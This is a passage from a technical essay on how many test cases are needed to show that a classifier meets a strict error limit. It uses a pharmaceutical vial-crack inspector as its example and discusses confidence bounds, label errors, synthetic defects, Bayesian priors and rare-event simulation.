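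Here p₀ is the limit and p is the true rate the supplier expects. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the supplier's risk (z₁ = 0.84 for 20%) and the buyer's risk (z₂ = 1.64 for 5%). With a limit of 1% and an expected rate of 0.5%, the formula gives about 1,990 cracked vials. The exact calculation gives about 1,940, nearly two years' supply, with up to 12 misses allowed.

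Because of the denominator, a classifier only slightly better than its limit needs many test cases. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are needed when the error limit is 10%. A system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 cases for an 80% chance of passing. If the developers test 50 groups of cases separately and want no more than a 5% chance of wrongly approving any of them, each group needs 450 cases. If the true error rate is 9%, each group needs 13,407.

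With 50 tests there are 50 chances of a lucky pass, so Priye and colleagues allow each test only a fiftieth of the 5% risk, which raises the requirement from 179 to 450. That correction is necessary if the developers will use the system for whichever groups pass. A factory that accepts a classifier only if it passes for every type of crack doesn't need the correction, because a classifier that is bad at one type still has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that type. The factory will reject good classifiers more often, though, because they have more tests to pass.

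### Haralick's compromise between buyer and seller

Haralick found that the alternative rule, accepting any machine whose measured error rate is within the limit, is weak for inspection machines that must be almost perfect. If the limit is 1 error in 10,000 and a machine makes at most one error in 10,000 trials, the probability that its true error rate is within the limit is only 0.448. The probability rises to 0.594 with at most two errors in 20,000 trials, and to 0.833 with at most ten in 100,000.

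The rule is weak because classifiers somewhat worse than the limit often do well by luck. With a limit of 1%, a classifier that misses 2% of cracked vials has a 40% chance of missing no more than one in a test of 100. More testing helps slowly. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) calculates, at 90% confidence, that when the measured failure rate is 10%, the true rate could be as high as 17.8% after 50 trials, 15.0% after 100 and 13.3% after 200.

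Haralick proposed a slightly stricter rule. Multiply the number of trials N by the limit f₀, and accept the machine if it makes no more than N × f₀ − 1 errors. This makes two probabilities equal: that a machine which passes meets the limit, and that a machine which meets the limit passes. Both depend only on the product N × f₀:

| N × f₀ | Errors allowed | Cracked vials needed for a 1% limit | Probability that the decision is right |
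|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 500 | 0.825 |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.875 |
| 20 | 19 | 2,000 | 0.912 |
| 40 | 39 | 4,000 | 0.937 |

Haralick suggests a product of at least 15 for 90% certainty, though his own table gives slightly less than 90% there.

With 1,000 cracked vials and a 1% limit, Haralick's test allows nine misses, whereas a test at 95% confidence allows only four. A classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would pass Haralick's test 46% of the time. The confidence test is stricter because it limits how often a classifier with a miss rate at or above the limit can pass. Haralick instead calculates how likely a classifier that has passed is to meet the limit, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know.

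His calculation needs an assumption about the true error rates of the machines on offer. He assumes that all rates from zero up to some multiple of the limit, such as ten times, are equally likely. The choice of multiple makes little difference, because machines with error rates far above the limit almost never pass. The assumption that rates are spread evenly matters much more. If every machine on the market had a true miss rate of 1.2%, about a quarter of them would pass a test with 1,000 vials, and none of those would meet the limit.

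A confidence bound needs no such assumption, but buyers easily misread it. Suppose suppliers offer 100 machines, of which ten miss 0.1% of cracked vials and 90 miss 1.2%. About seven of the good machines and about two of the bad ones pass the test with 299 vials and no misses allowed. Roughly a quarter of the accepted machines therefore exceed the 1% limit, even though each bad machine had less than a 3% chance of passing. This happens because the bad machines greatly outnumber the good ones, the same kind of imbalance that causes low precision on the vial line.

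### Why the choice of bound matters at low error rates

Some certification methods use Hoeffding's inequality instead of the exact bound. Its one-sided version puts the upper bound at

measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)),

where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The formula covers errors of degree as well as simple misses, so it allows for as much random variation as a scale from 0 to 1 permits. A simple count of misses varies that much only when the miss rate is near 50%, and far less when it is near zero.

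For a test without misses, the difference is enormous:

| Limit | Cases needed, exact bound | Cases needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |

At a 1% limit, Hoeffding's inequality would require 15 years' supply of cracked vials. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, compares Hoeffding's inequality with the exact calculation for a classifier with 38 errors in 100 trials. The gap is still modest there. A two-sided version of Hoeffding's formula puts the true rate between 26% and 50%, and the exact calculation puts it between 30% and 47%. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) gives an example with a lower limit of 10%, and corrects for trying many thresholds at once, which makes every bound stricter. With that correction, even a perfect detector can't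 meet the limit with 200 cases under Hoeffding's inequality, while the exact bound needs only 73 cases without an error.

Pai's figure of 26,393 images for the aircraft example also comes from Hoeffding's inequality. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a certification scheme based on the inequality, concedes that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are already safe enough. There is little reason to accept this risk when each prediction is simply right or wrong, and *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends always using the exact binomial bound in that case.

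Langford also warns against the textbook method of adding two standard deviations to the measured error rate. If a classifier makes no errors, the measured standard deviation is zero, so this method puts the upper bound at zero after any number of trials, even five.

### Images that are not separate cases

All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent, which Langford calls the one assumption that nobody can verify. Several photographs of the same vial clearly break it. If each vial supplies m images, and the results for two images of the same vial have a correlation of ρ, then n images carry about as much information as

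n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With 300 images of 60 cracked vials, five of each, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 100. A test without misses then supports a limit of about 3% instead of 1%.

*The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports that the effective number also depends on what the tester wants to estimate. In its experiment with documents, 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for estimating a median, and about 621 for estimating the level that 95% of values stay below. The adjustment is also hard to apply to the zero-failure rule, because ρ can't be estimated from a test in which every result is the same. The company can avoid the problem by counting each vial once, as the breast-screening study did with examinations.

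A more serious error is to put images of the same object in both the training set and the test set. Jahan, Esha and colleagues measured the effect of this in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026), using 4,160 photographs of 172 pieces of household and medical waste. When they split the photographs at random, 155 of the 172 objects ended up in both sets. One network trained from scratch had an F1 score of 98.2% on this split, but 79.5% on objects it had never seen. It missed 13% of the medical waste among those new objects.

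Networks pretrained on a large general collection of photographs lost only one or two points. But all three that Jahan and colleagues tested on the random division scored 100%, so the test could not distinguish between them. The errors on unseen objects were concentrated in a few items, and all 11 pretrained networks misclassified every photograph of one potato peel.

*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar effect in images made from malware. Accuracy fell by 5.3 to 10.5 percentage points when near-copies were removed from four collections that contained many of them. Two collections with few near-copies showed no measurable loss.

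Shared recording conditions do not always have such an effect. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* compared a random division of the nuts with one that kept all nuts from the same recording session together. Average balanced accuracy was 81.5% with the random division and 82.8% with the grouped one, so shared sessions gave the models no visible advantage. The researchers still kept the grouped division because it was more cautious. A factory can't know beforehand whether shared conditions will affect its own results, and keeping each vial's images together has no downside.

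### How wrong labels swamp a low limit

Suppose the company wants to show a miss rate of at most 0.1% and collects 2,995 vials labelled "cracked", but 0.5% of those labels are wrong, so about 15 of the vials are good. A perfect classifier accepts all 15, and the testers count them as misses. The measured miss rate is 0.5%, five times the limit, and the classifier has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing the test.

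Labeling errors in the other direction can hide a classifier's misses. If the inspectors who label the vials overlook 0.5% of the cracked ones, the test doesn't count those vials as cracked. Their cracks are probably the hardest to see, so the classifier may miss them too. If it misses all of them and catches the rest, its measured miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate is 0.5%.

The problem is much worse if the company labels ordinary production. Suppose 1,000 of a million vials are cracked. If 0.5% of the labels are wrong, about 5,000 good vials would be labelled as cracked, and a perfect classifier would appear to miss 83% of the vials with that label.

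When a classifier seems to have made a mistake, the label is often what's wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that classifiers find difficult, have wrong labels. But checking only the apparent mistakes makes the test result too favourable, because it corrects labels that make right answers wrongly count as errors and leaves in place those that hide real misses. Having other AI models check the labels doesn't solve the problem either. On one group of images in the same study, automated judges marked 17% of the labels as wrong, when 32% were.

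The labels therefore need a more reliable source than the classifier under test, and whoever checks them should not know how it classified the items. For cracked seals, that source can be a leak test. Physical examination may still leave doubtful cases. The hazelnut researchers cut open kernels that looked healthy from outside, and a few internal defects remained ambiguous. A factory should decide how to count such cases before the acceptance test.

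### Second attempts and retraining

A 5% chance of passing a bad classifier applies to one attempt. If a supplier submits ten versions exactly at the limit, and the company tests each on fresh vials, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

Extending a test after a bad result has a similar effect. Suppose the company tests 299 cracked vials and the classifier misses one. One miss is acceptable in a test of 473, so the testers add 174 vials. If there is a second miss, they extend the test to 628, where two misses are acceptable. Each test is valid by itself, but a classifier exactly at the limit has a 9.3% chance of passing the combined procedure, almost double the intended 5%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) therefore requires testers to fix the sample size before they see any results. Testers who want to stop early or continue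 need a sequential procedure, which sets stricter pass rules to allow for repeated looks at the data.

Reusing the same vials is worse than repeating the test on new ones. Suppose a classifier with a miss rate of 5% misses 15 of 299 test vials. The developers add those 15 to the training data, and the new version memorises them. It then misses none of the 299 but may still miss 5% of other cracked vials. Langford's bound no longer applies, because it requires the developers to commit to a classifier without knowledge of the test cases.

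Wiesbrock points out that developers cannot correct a single fault in a neural network as programmers can in conventional software. Retraining adjusts many parameters at once, so it can introduce errors on vials that the old version classified correctly. The new version therefore needs its own test on cracked vials that its developers have not seen. Collecting these takes the vial company another three and a half months. The company can save time by setting aside a second test set at the start, but this leaves fewer cracked vials for training.

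### What artificial defects can replace

Because real defects are so scarce, a company may want to make its own, either by cracking good vials on purpose (seeded defects) or by editing pictures of good vials to show cracks (synthetic defects). Either method can supply 299 cases in days.

The test result then applies to artificial cracks. Suppose the workshop can make only wide cracks, of which the current classifier misses 1 in 900. The classifier would have a 72% chance of catching 299 of them in a row, compared with 5% for the real mix of wide and hairline cracks. The company would probably conclude that the miss rate for the real mix was below 1%, although it is exactly 1%.

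Synthetic defects can differ from real ones in less obvious ways. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) studied reusable containers that factories use to move parts. They made synthetic damage by pasting textures onto pictures of undamaged containers, and trained a classifier to recognise it. On real damage, the classifier had an AUC of 0.70. When they trained it with 10% of the available real defects instead, the AUC was 0.88.

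Wahyudi and colleagues also compared how synthetic and real damage change the list of numbers a neural network computes from each picture. An angle of 0° between the two changes would mean they have the same direction, and unrelated changes would give 90°. The angle was 73°, compared with 23° between two halves of the real damage examples. On pictures of textured surfaces from a standard public collection, the angle was 42°, and training on synthetic defects worked as well as training on real ones. A factory therefore can't assume that good results on public data will carry over to its own products.

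This experiment was about training, so it is only indirect evidence about testing. But if a classifier learns little about real damage from synthetic examples, it is evidently responding to different features in real and synthetic damage, and its miss rates could differ widely between them.

Synthetic defects are more useful as a supplement. In *SynSur* (2026), replacing real defects with synthetic ones in training lowered a surface-defect detector's average precision, a summary score from 0 to 1, from 0.595 to 0.294. Adding synthetic defects to the full set of real ones gave 0.606, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. In the container study, three methods reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90 without any real defects, using synthetic damage only to help learn what undamaged containers look like.

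Synthetic defects can also help a company choose between detectors before it has any examples of real defects. In *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection under Data Scarcity*, Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to add defects at four levels of severity to pictures of defect-free products. For each product, they then picked the detector that did best on the faintest defects. On real defects, its AUC was on average 0.016 below that of the best available detector for that product. Using the best single detector for all products left a gap of 0.029. More severe synthetic defects were less useful for choosing because most detectors found them easily.

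Pröll and colleagues then applied the method to water turbines, for which they had no pictures of real damage from the same camera system. The detectors reached an average AUC of 0.98 on synthetic damage. The researchers considered this enough to begin using the system under supervision, but said they would need pictures of real damage to find out whether it detects real damage equally well.

The vial company can use artificial cracks in the same way. If the classifier misses a realistic one, its developers have found a weakness without using up a real cracked vial. They learn less when it catches one. If the classifier catches 29 real cracked vials and 1,000 artificial ones, the real vials show only that its miss rate is at most 10%. The company could use the artificial ones to lower that figure only if it showed that the classifier misses both kinds about equally often, and at a 1% limit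 that comparison would take hundreds of real cracked vials.

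## Requirements too strict to show by testing alone

Some safety targets are so strict that nobody can collect enough test cases to show that a system meets them. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, a system must therefore run without failure for

t ≥ ln 20 / λ, or about 3/λ hours.

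The zero-failure rule also applies to hours of operation instead of cases. The highest failure rate allowed at SIL 3, and for hazardous failures in aviation, is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testing against that limit takes 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years for one system. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 3.4 years, provided they all run the same software in realistic conditions.

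The vial line has the same problem at a much looser target. To reach SIL 1, the classifier could miss no more than about 1 in 11,400 cracked vials. To show this by testing, it would have to catch about 34,000 cracked vials without a miss, and the line would take 34 years to produce that many.

### Why longer testing does not rescue critical software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability that flight software needs. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. The calculation assumes that every input has the same chance of causing a failure. If that chance changed during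 a mission, the test would have to be even longer.

Extrapolating from faults already fixed does not make the required testing practical. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even less promising for a neural network, because retraining does not remove one fault at a time. Butler and Finelli also rejected the argument that several separately written programs would almost never fail together, because testing that claim takes just as long.

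They allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely and that developers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 1.3 years. This exception doesn't help when testing a frozen classifier for a miss rate of 10⁻⁷. A computer could run the classifier on 30 million stored images in about five weeks at that speed, but each image would have to show a different cracked vial, and the line would need 30,000 years to produce that many.

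### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a period without failures says about the future. Suppose an observer has no prior opinion about the failure rate, and the system has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

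After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about 1 chance in 1,000 of lasting another million.

An observer who already trusts the system can claim higher reliability from the same test. In the simplest version of the formula, prior trust counts as b extra hours of failure-free running, so t₀ becomes b + t₀. To reach even odds of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer needs a b of 999,000, so the test supplies only a thousandth of the total.

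One source of prior trust in a system is the record of the method used to develop it. If all n earlier products of the method met their targets, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives the next product a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its target. After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92%, which is far from near-certainty. Developers also seldom have good evidence that the earlier products met such strict targets.

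Littlewood and Strigini held that software should still face the same numerical requirements as the rest of a system, and that one remedy is to design systems that do not need near-perfect software. British nuclear power guidelines, for example, did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so other protection had to provide any further reduction in risk.

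Many readers took 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ as a universal limit on what anyone can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their look back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied that they had never set a universal limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers now make very long simulated tests practical. The main doubts are then whether the test equipment works properly and whether the procedure for judging each answer is right, which for a classifier means whether the labels are right.

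### How many miles a driverless car needs

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied similar arithmetic to driverless cars for RAND, a US research organisation. They compared the cars with human drivers in the United States, who in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The times in the table are for 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour:

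| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | For deaths | For reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

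Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their self-driving cars safe by test driving alone before they sell them. Their calculation assumes that failures are independent, that the failure rate per mile stays constant and that the rate for human drivers is known exactly.

The fleet size is the easiest assumption to challenge, and driverless fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars. One participant in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. However, a fleet that large would normally be in public use already, so its record would come too late to inform the decision to release the cars.

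In the same discussion in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) raises a more serious objection: each software update may invalidate the experience gathered before it. If the 100,000 cars received an update every week, each version would drive about 12 million miles. That is enough for the simplest test on injuries but less than a twentieth of what the simplest test on deaths requires. Koopman adds that the rate for human drivers varies greatly with conditions, which lets a company choose a flattering comparison.

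### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strong claims need strong prior beliefs, so one approach is to state the belief openly and interpret it as pessimistically as possible. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that an assessor can rarely justify a complete probability distribution for the failure rate. A single statement, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻³, is easier to defend. Infinitely many distributions fit that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference selects the one that leaves the assessor with the least confidence after the test.

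Suppose the vial company wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most p = 0.1%. Before the test, it has confidence θ that the rate is at most ε = 0.02%. The most pessimistic distribution that fits puts all of θ exactly at 0.02% and the rest just above 0.1%, where a bad classifier has the best chance of passing. After n cracked vials without a miss, the company's confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

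Setting this to 95% gives the size of the test:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.02% | Cracked vials needed, no misses allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 3,700 |
| 80% | about 1,950 |
| 90% | about 930 |
| 95% | 0 |

The ordinary rule requires 2,995 vials, so a prior confidence of 90% shortens vial collection by two years. At 95%, the company needs no test because it is already more confident than the test was meant to make it. At 50%, the method requires more vials than the ordinary rule.

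This method depends on the prior belief. To justify 90% confidence in a miss rate of 0.02% by testing alone, the company would need to test about 11,500 cracked vials without a miss, so the belief has to come from another source, such as long experience with the same classifier on an identical line. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds the same dependence for road tests, where relatively high prior confidence could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level.

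Learned systems do fail in operation, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a more general calculation that allows for failures. The records then need to show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study classifiers that can make two kinds of error. Their example is a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In 50,000 decisions, it twice intervenes needlessly and twice fails to intervene when it should. A coarse log would record four failures without distinguishing the two kinds. Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

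Sorting the errors is also difficult. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been needless or may have prevented a crash. An analyst has to simulate what the car would have done if the monitor had not braked, and the answer depends on the simulation.

### Making rare failures common in a simulator

Engineers can also simulate dangerous conditions far more often than they occur and then correct for it. In this method, called importance sampling, each failure counts with the weight

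(how often its conditions occur in use) / (how often they occur in the simulation).

For example, the camera that reads No Entry signs might face a low sun in 1 approach in 10,000, and its network might miss half of the signs then but none otherwise. The true miss rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, so 1,000 ordinary simulated approaches would probably include no misses. If engineers put a low sun in half of the approaches, they would see about 250 misses. Weighting each miss by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 corrects for the extra low-sun approaches and gives an estimated miss rate of 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵, which matches the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about five million approaches to produce as many misses.

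Two related methods require less knowledge of where the failures are. The cross-entropy method searches for good simulation settings by repeatedly shifting them towards the runs that came closest to failing. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. If a car's distance to an obstacle has to fall through six levels before a crash, and the chance of reaching each level from the one before is one in ten, the crash probability is 10⁻⁶. Engineers can estimate each of these chances from a few hundred runs that start at the previous level.

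All three methods depend on the simulator's accuracy. If low sun really occurs in 1 approach in 1,000, the estimate in the example is ten times too low, however many runs the engineers add. They may also miss a cause of failure, such as a faded sign, because they never simulated it. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* warns that these methods usually produce only an estimate or an approximate confidence interval. To show that a classifier meets a strict limit, engineers need a bound that holds for a finite number of runs, even if they decide when to stop by watching the results.

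### Proving most cases and testing the rest

The same paper combines testing with proof. Its method divides the possible inputs into regions and uses an automatic solver to prove that the program behaves correctly throughout a region. Where the solver fails, the method runs the program on random inputs from that region alone. If the unproved regions receive a share w of all inputs in use, and the limit on the failure rate is τ, the number of failure-free runs falls from 3/τ to

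3w / τ.

For a limit of 10⁻⁹, a proof that covers all but a thousandth of the inputs cuts the test from three billion runs to three million. If it covers all but a millionth, 3,000 runs are enough. These figures are calculations, but the paper also reports experiments on small programs. One program classified the load on a computer system, and the experiment tested whether the rate of high loads was above or below a set limit. The combined method decided this after about 520 runs, even when the true rate was extremely close to the limit. Plain sampling had not decided after 200,000 runs when the true rate was within 0.05 percentage points of the limit.

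The method requires knowing how often each input occurs in use, and its current version assumes that the input variables are independent whole numbers. Neither condition holds for photographs, and proofs about image classifiers cover too few of the possible inputs. In VNN-COMP, the proofs for one network held only in tiny neighbourhoods around 66% of the test images. Even if these neighbourhoods covered 66% of all the images the camera could capture, w would be 0.34 and the test would shrink only by a factor of three. The approach is more promising for networks with a few physical inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks in ACAS Xu.

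### Weighting errors by how the system is used

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, built a reliability model for classifiers that does not require proof. It starts from an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The model divides the inputs into small cells and adds up

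probability of error = Σ (share of use in the cell) × (error rate within the cell).

To estimate the error rate within a cell, the developers make many slightly changed copies of an input and count how many the classifier gets wrong. They make the cells small enough to assume that every input in a cell has the same correct label, so nobody has to label the copies and a computer can test millions of them.

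The assumption about labels is reasonable for slight noise in an image of a wide crack, but doubtful for a hairline crack, which a small change to the pixels might erase. The operational profile is an even weaker point, because rare cells can dominate the result. Suppose 99.9% of use falls in cells with an error rate of 10⁻⁶ and the remaining 0.1% in cells with a rate of 10⁻². The total error rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the difficult cells actually receive 1% of use, the total is about 10⁻⁴, nine times as high. Developers who want to support a very low error rate therefore have to know precisely how often the rarest conditions occur.

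Dong and colleagues tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. They also suggest using its results as the prior belief in conservative Bayesian inference. That would give the belief a documented basis, but the final claim would depend on the assumptions of both methods.

### Extrapolating from the classifier's scores

An ordinary test records only whether the classifier caught each defect, but the scores show how narrowly it did so. Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, use this extra information by assuming that the scores of one class follow a bell curve. If the threshold is at zero and the scores of the defective items have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the miss rate is

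Φ(−μ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Günther and Liggesmeyer then allow for the uncertainty in μ and σ, which gives a higher figure.

Günther and Liggesmeyer tried this on a public set of breast cancer records. The classifier missed 0.8% of the cancers in the test half, or 1 in 120. The bell curve gave an estimate of 1.6%, with an upper bound of 6.4%. The exact binomial bound for one miss in 120 is 3.9% at 95% confidence. The two bounds do not mean quite the same thing, but assuming a bell curve brought no visible benefit here. The scores for the harmless cases did not follow a bell curve, and Günther and Liggesmeyer regard the result for that class as unreliable.

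Extrapolation becomes riskier the further it goes beyond the test data. Suppose the average cracked vial scores 4.75 standard deviations above the threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, the miss rate is one in a million. But if 1 crack in 1,000 is invisible to the camera, the true miss rate is about 1 in 1,000. A test with 100 cracked vials has a 90% chance of including no such crack, and its scores would then show nothing unusual.

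Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the risk of rare floods, fits a curve only to the most extreme observations, so it doesn't assume a shape for the whole distribution. Suppose 1% of cracked vials score less than 0.3 above the threshold, and 0.1% score less than 0.2 above it. If the share continues to fall tenfold with each step of 0.1, it reaches 0.001% at the threshold, which is the predicted miss rate. This prediction depends on the trend continuing beyond the data, and a separate group of invisible cracks would invalidate it just as easily.

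### Forecasting rare language model outputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested this kind of extrapolation on language models, where they could check the forecasts. Developers evaluate a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users send it billions. The model may therefore give users a harmful answer that it never gave in the evaluation.

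A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability p of producing the harmful behaviour. The researchers converted each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. In the upper tail, they assumed a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of the share of queries with a higher score. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extended it to predict the most dangerous query in a much larger set.

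In the main test, another model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of a range of dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

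The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method may therefore help developers decide where to look for problems, but it is too erratic to show compliance with a strict limit.

Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation queries come from the same source as the queries received in use. They acknowledge that ten scores are few and that the evaluation may not reach the true tail. Their forecasts span about two or three orders of magnitude, while extrapolating from 1,000 cracked vials to a miss rate of 10⁻⁷ would span four.

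### How much doubt a strict claim can bear

Sceptics hold that nobody can justify claiming a very low failure probability for a learned component before it has been in use for a long time. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, yet acknowledges that demonstrating such high reliability this way is very difficult. Supporters of the newer methods reply that they claim a low probability only under stated assumptions, which others can examine.

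The reply is fair, but a strict claim also requires near-certainty about the assumptions. Suppose a method gives the vial classifier a miss rate of one in a million if its assumption holds, and ordinary testing supports 1 in 1,000 whether it holds or not. If the company is 95% sure of the assumption, the miss rate it should expect is

0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵.

That is 50 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. To get down to even two in a million, the company would have to be 99.9% sure of its assumption. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper describes a stricter version of this calculation, in which the system always fails if the assumption is false.

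For camera-based classifiers and targets near 10⁻⁷, the sceptics have the better case. None of these methods has demonstrated such a rate for a learned image classifier, and assumptions about rare images are hard to confirm without collecting them. The methods are more convincing when they support a limit three or ten times stricter than testing alone can show. The vial company could reasonably use well-documented experience to shorten its test of a 0.1% limit. For the SIL 1 limit of 1 in 11,400, it would do better to add a second safeguard, so that the classifier only has to meet a limit the company can test.

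## When field conditions differ from the test: rare subgroups and drift

An acceptance test result applies to the mix of defects, the equipment and the surroundings in that test. All three can change in production, so a classifier that passed may later exceed its error limit.

### How a total hides a rare type of crack

On the vial line, suppose that 1% of the cracked seals have a crack under the edge of the cap, where the camera barely sees it. The classifier misses half of these hidden cracks and 0.5% of all others. Its overall miss rate is

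0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.995%,

which meets the 1% limit. Five of the ten escapes a year come from a type of crack that occurs only ten times a year.

The company then changes its seal supplier, and hidden cracks rise to 10% of the total. The miss rate becomes

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.45%.

Escapes rise from 10 to about 55 a year, although the classifier detects each type of crack as well as before. It never had much margin, because an eleventh hidden crack a year would have pushed it over the limit. A test with 300 cracked vials would have given little warning, because it would contain only about three hidden cracks, far too few to measure their miss rate.

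### Separate limits for each subgroup

The company can protect itself by applying the limit to each subgroup. The overall miss rate is a weighted average of the subgroups' rates, so it can't exceed the highest one. If every subgroup meets a 1% limit, the total meets it too, whatever mix the suppliers deliver. Meeting the limit in every subgroup is equivalent to meeting it overall for the worst possible mix, as long as the list of subgroups is complete and the miss rate within each one stays the same.

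The drawback is the number of samples. Each subgroup needs its own 299 cracked vials without a miss, and the line would take 30 years to produce 299 hidden cracks at the old supplier's rate. A cheaper approach is to choose the worst mix that the classifier has to withstand, much as flood engineers choose a return period. If hidden cracks may make up as much as 10% of the total, and the limit for other cracks is 0.5%, the limit for hidden cracks is

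(1% − 0.9 × 0.5%) / 0.1 = 5.5%.

The company needs 53 hidden cracks to show this with no misses, plus 598 others for the 0.5% limit. Collecting 53 hidden cracks still takes about five years at ten a year, but just over six months at the new supplier's rate.

Engineers usually choose subgroups for which they have a physical reason to expect different error rates, such as crack types, suppliers or camera stations. The draft Annex 22 suggests a similar list. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the failure rate is about the same throughout each class, but he admits that hardly anyone can do this systematically with realistic resources. Five crack types, four suppliers and three lighting conditions make 60 combinations, which would need almost 18,000 cracked vials at 299 per combination.

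Developers can also look for weak subgroups in the test results, but chance produces many false leads. If 1,200 cracked vials fall into 60 subgroups of 20, and the true miss rate is 1% in all of them, about 11 subgroups will contain at least one miss and so have a measured miss rate of 5% or more. Developers therefore need fresh vials to confirm that a suspicious subgroup is worse.

Sometimes a subgroup needs a separate limit for fairness. In an example from Wiesbrock, a train's camera system may miss at most one person in 100 million (10⁻⁸) on the tracks. It misses people with light skin at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and people with dark skin at 2 × 10⁻⁸. With equal numbers of each, the average is about 10⁻⁸, so the system roughly meets the requirement even though people with dark skin face 200 times the risk. Wiesbrock argues that German constitutional law and ethics require the limit to hold for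 every skin colour.

### Training for the worst subgroup

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which hidden cracks carry only 1% of the weight among cracked vials. In distributionally robust optimisation, developers instead look for the model with the smallest value of

max(L₁, L₂, …),

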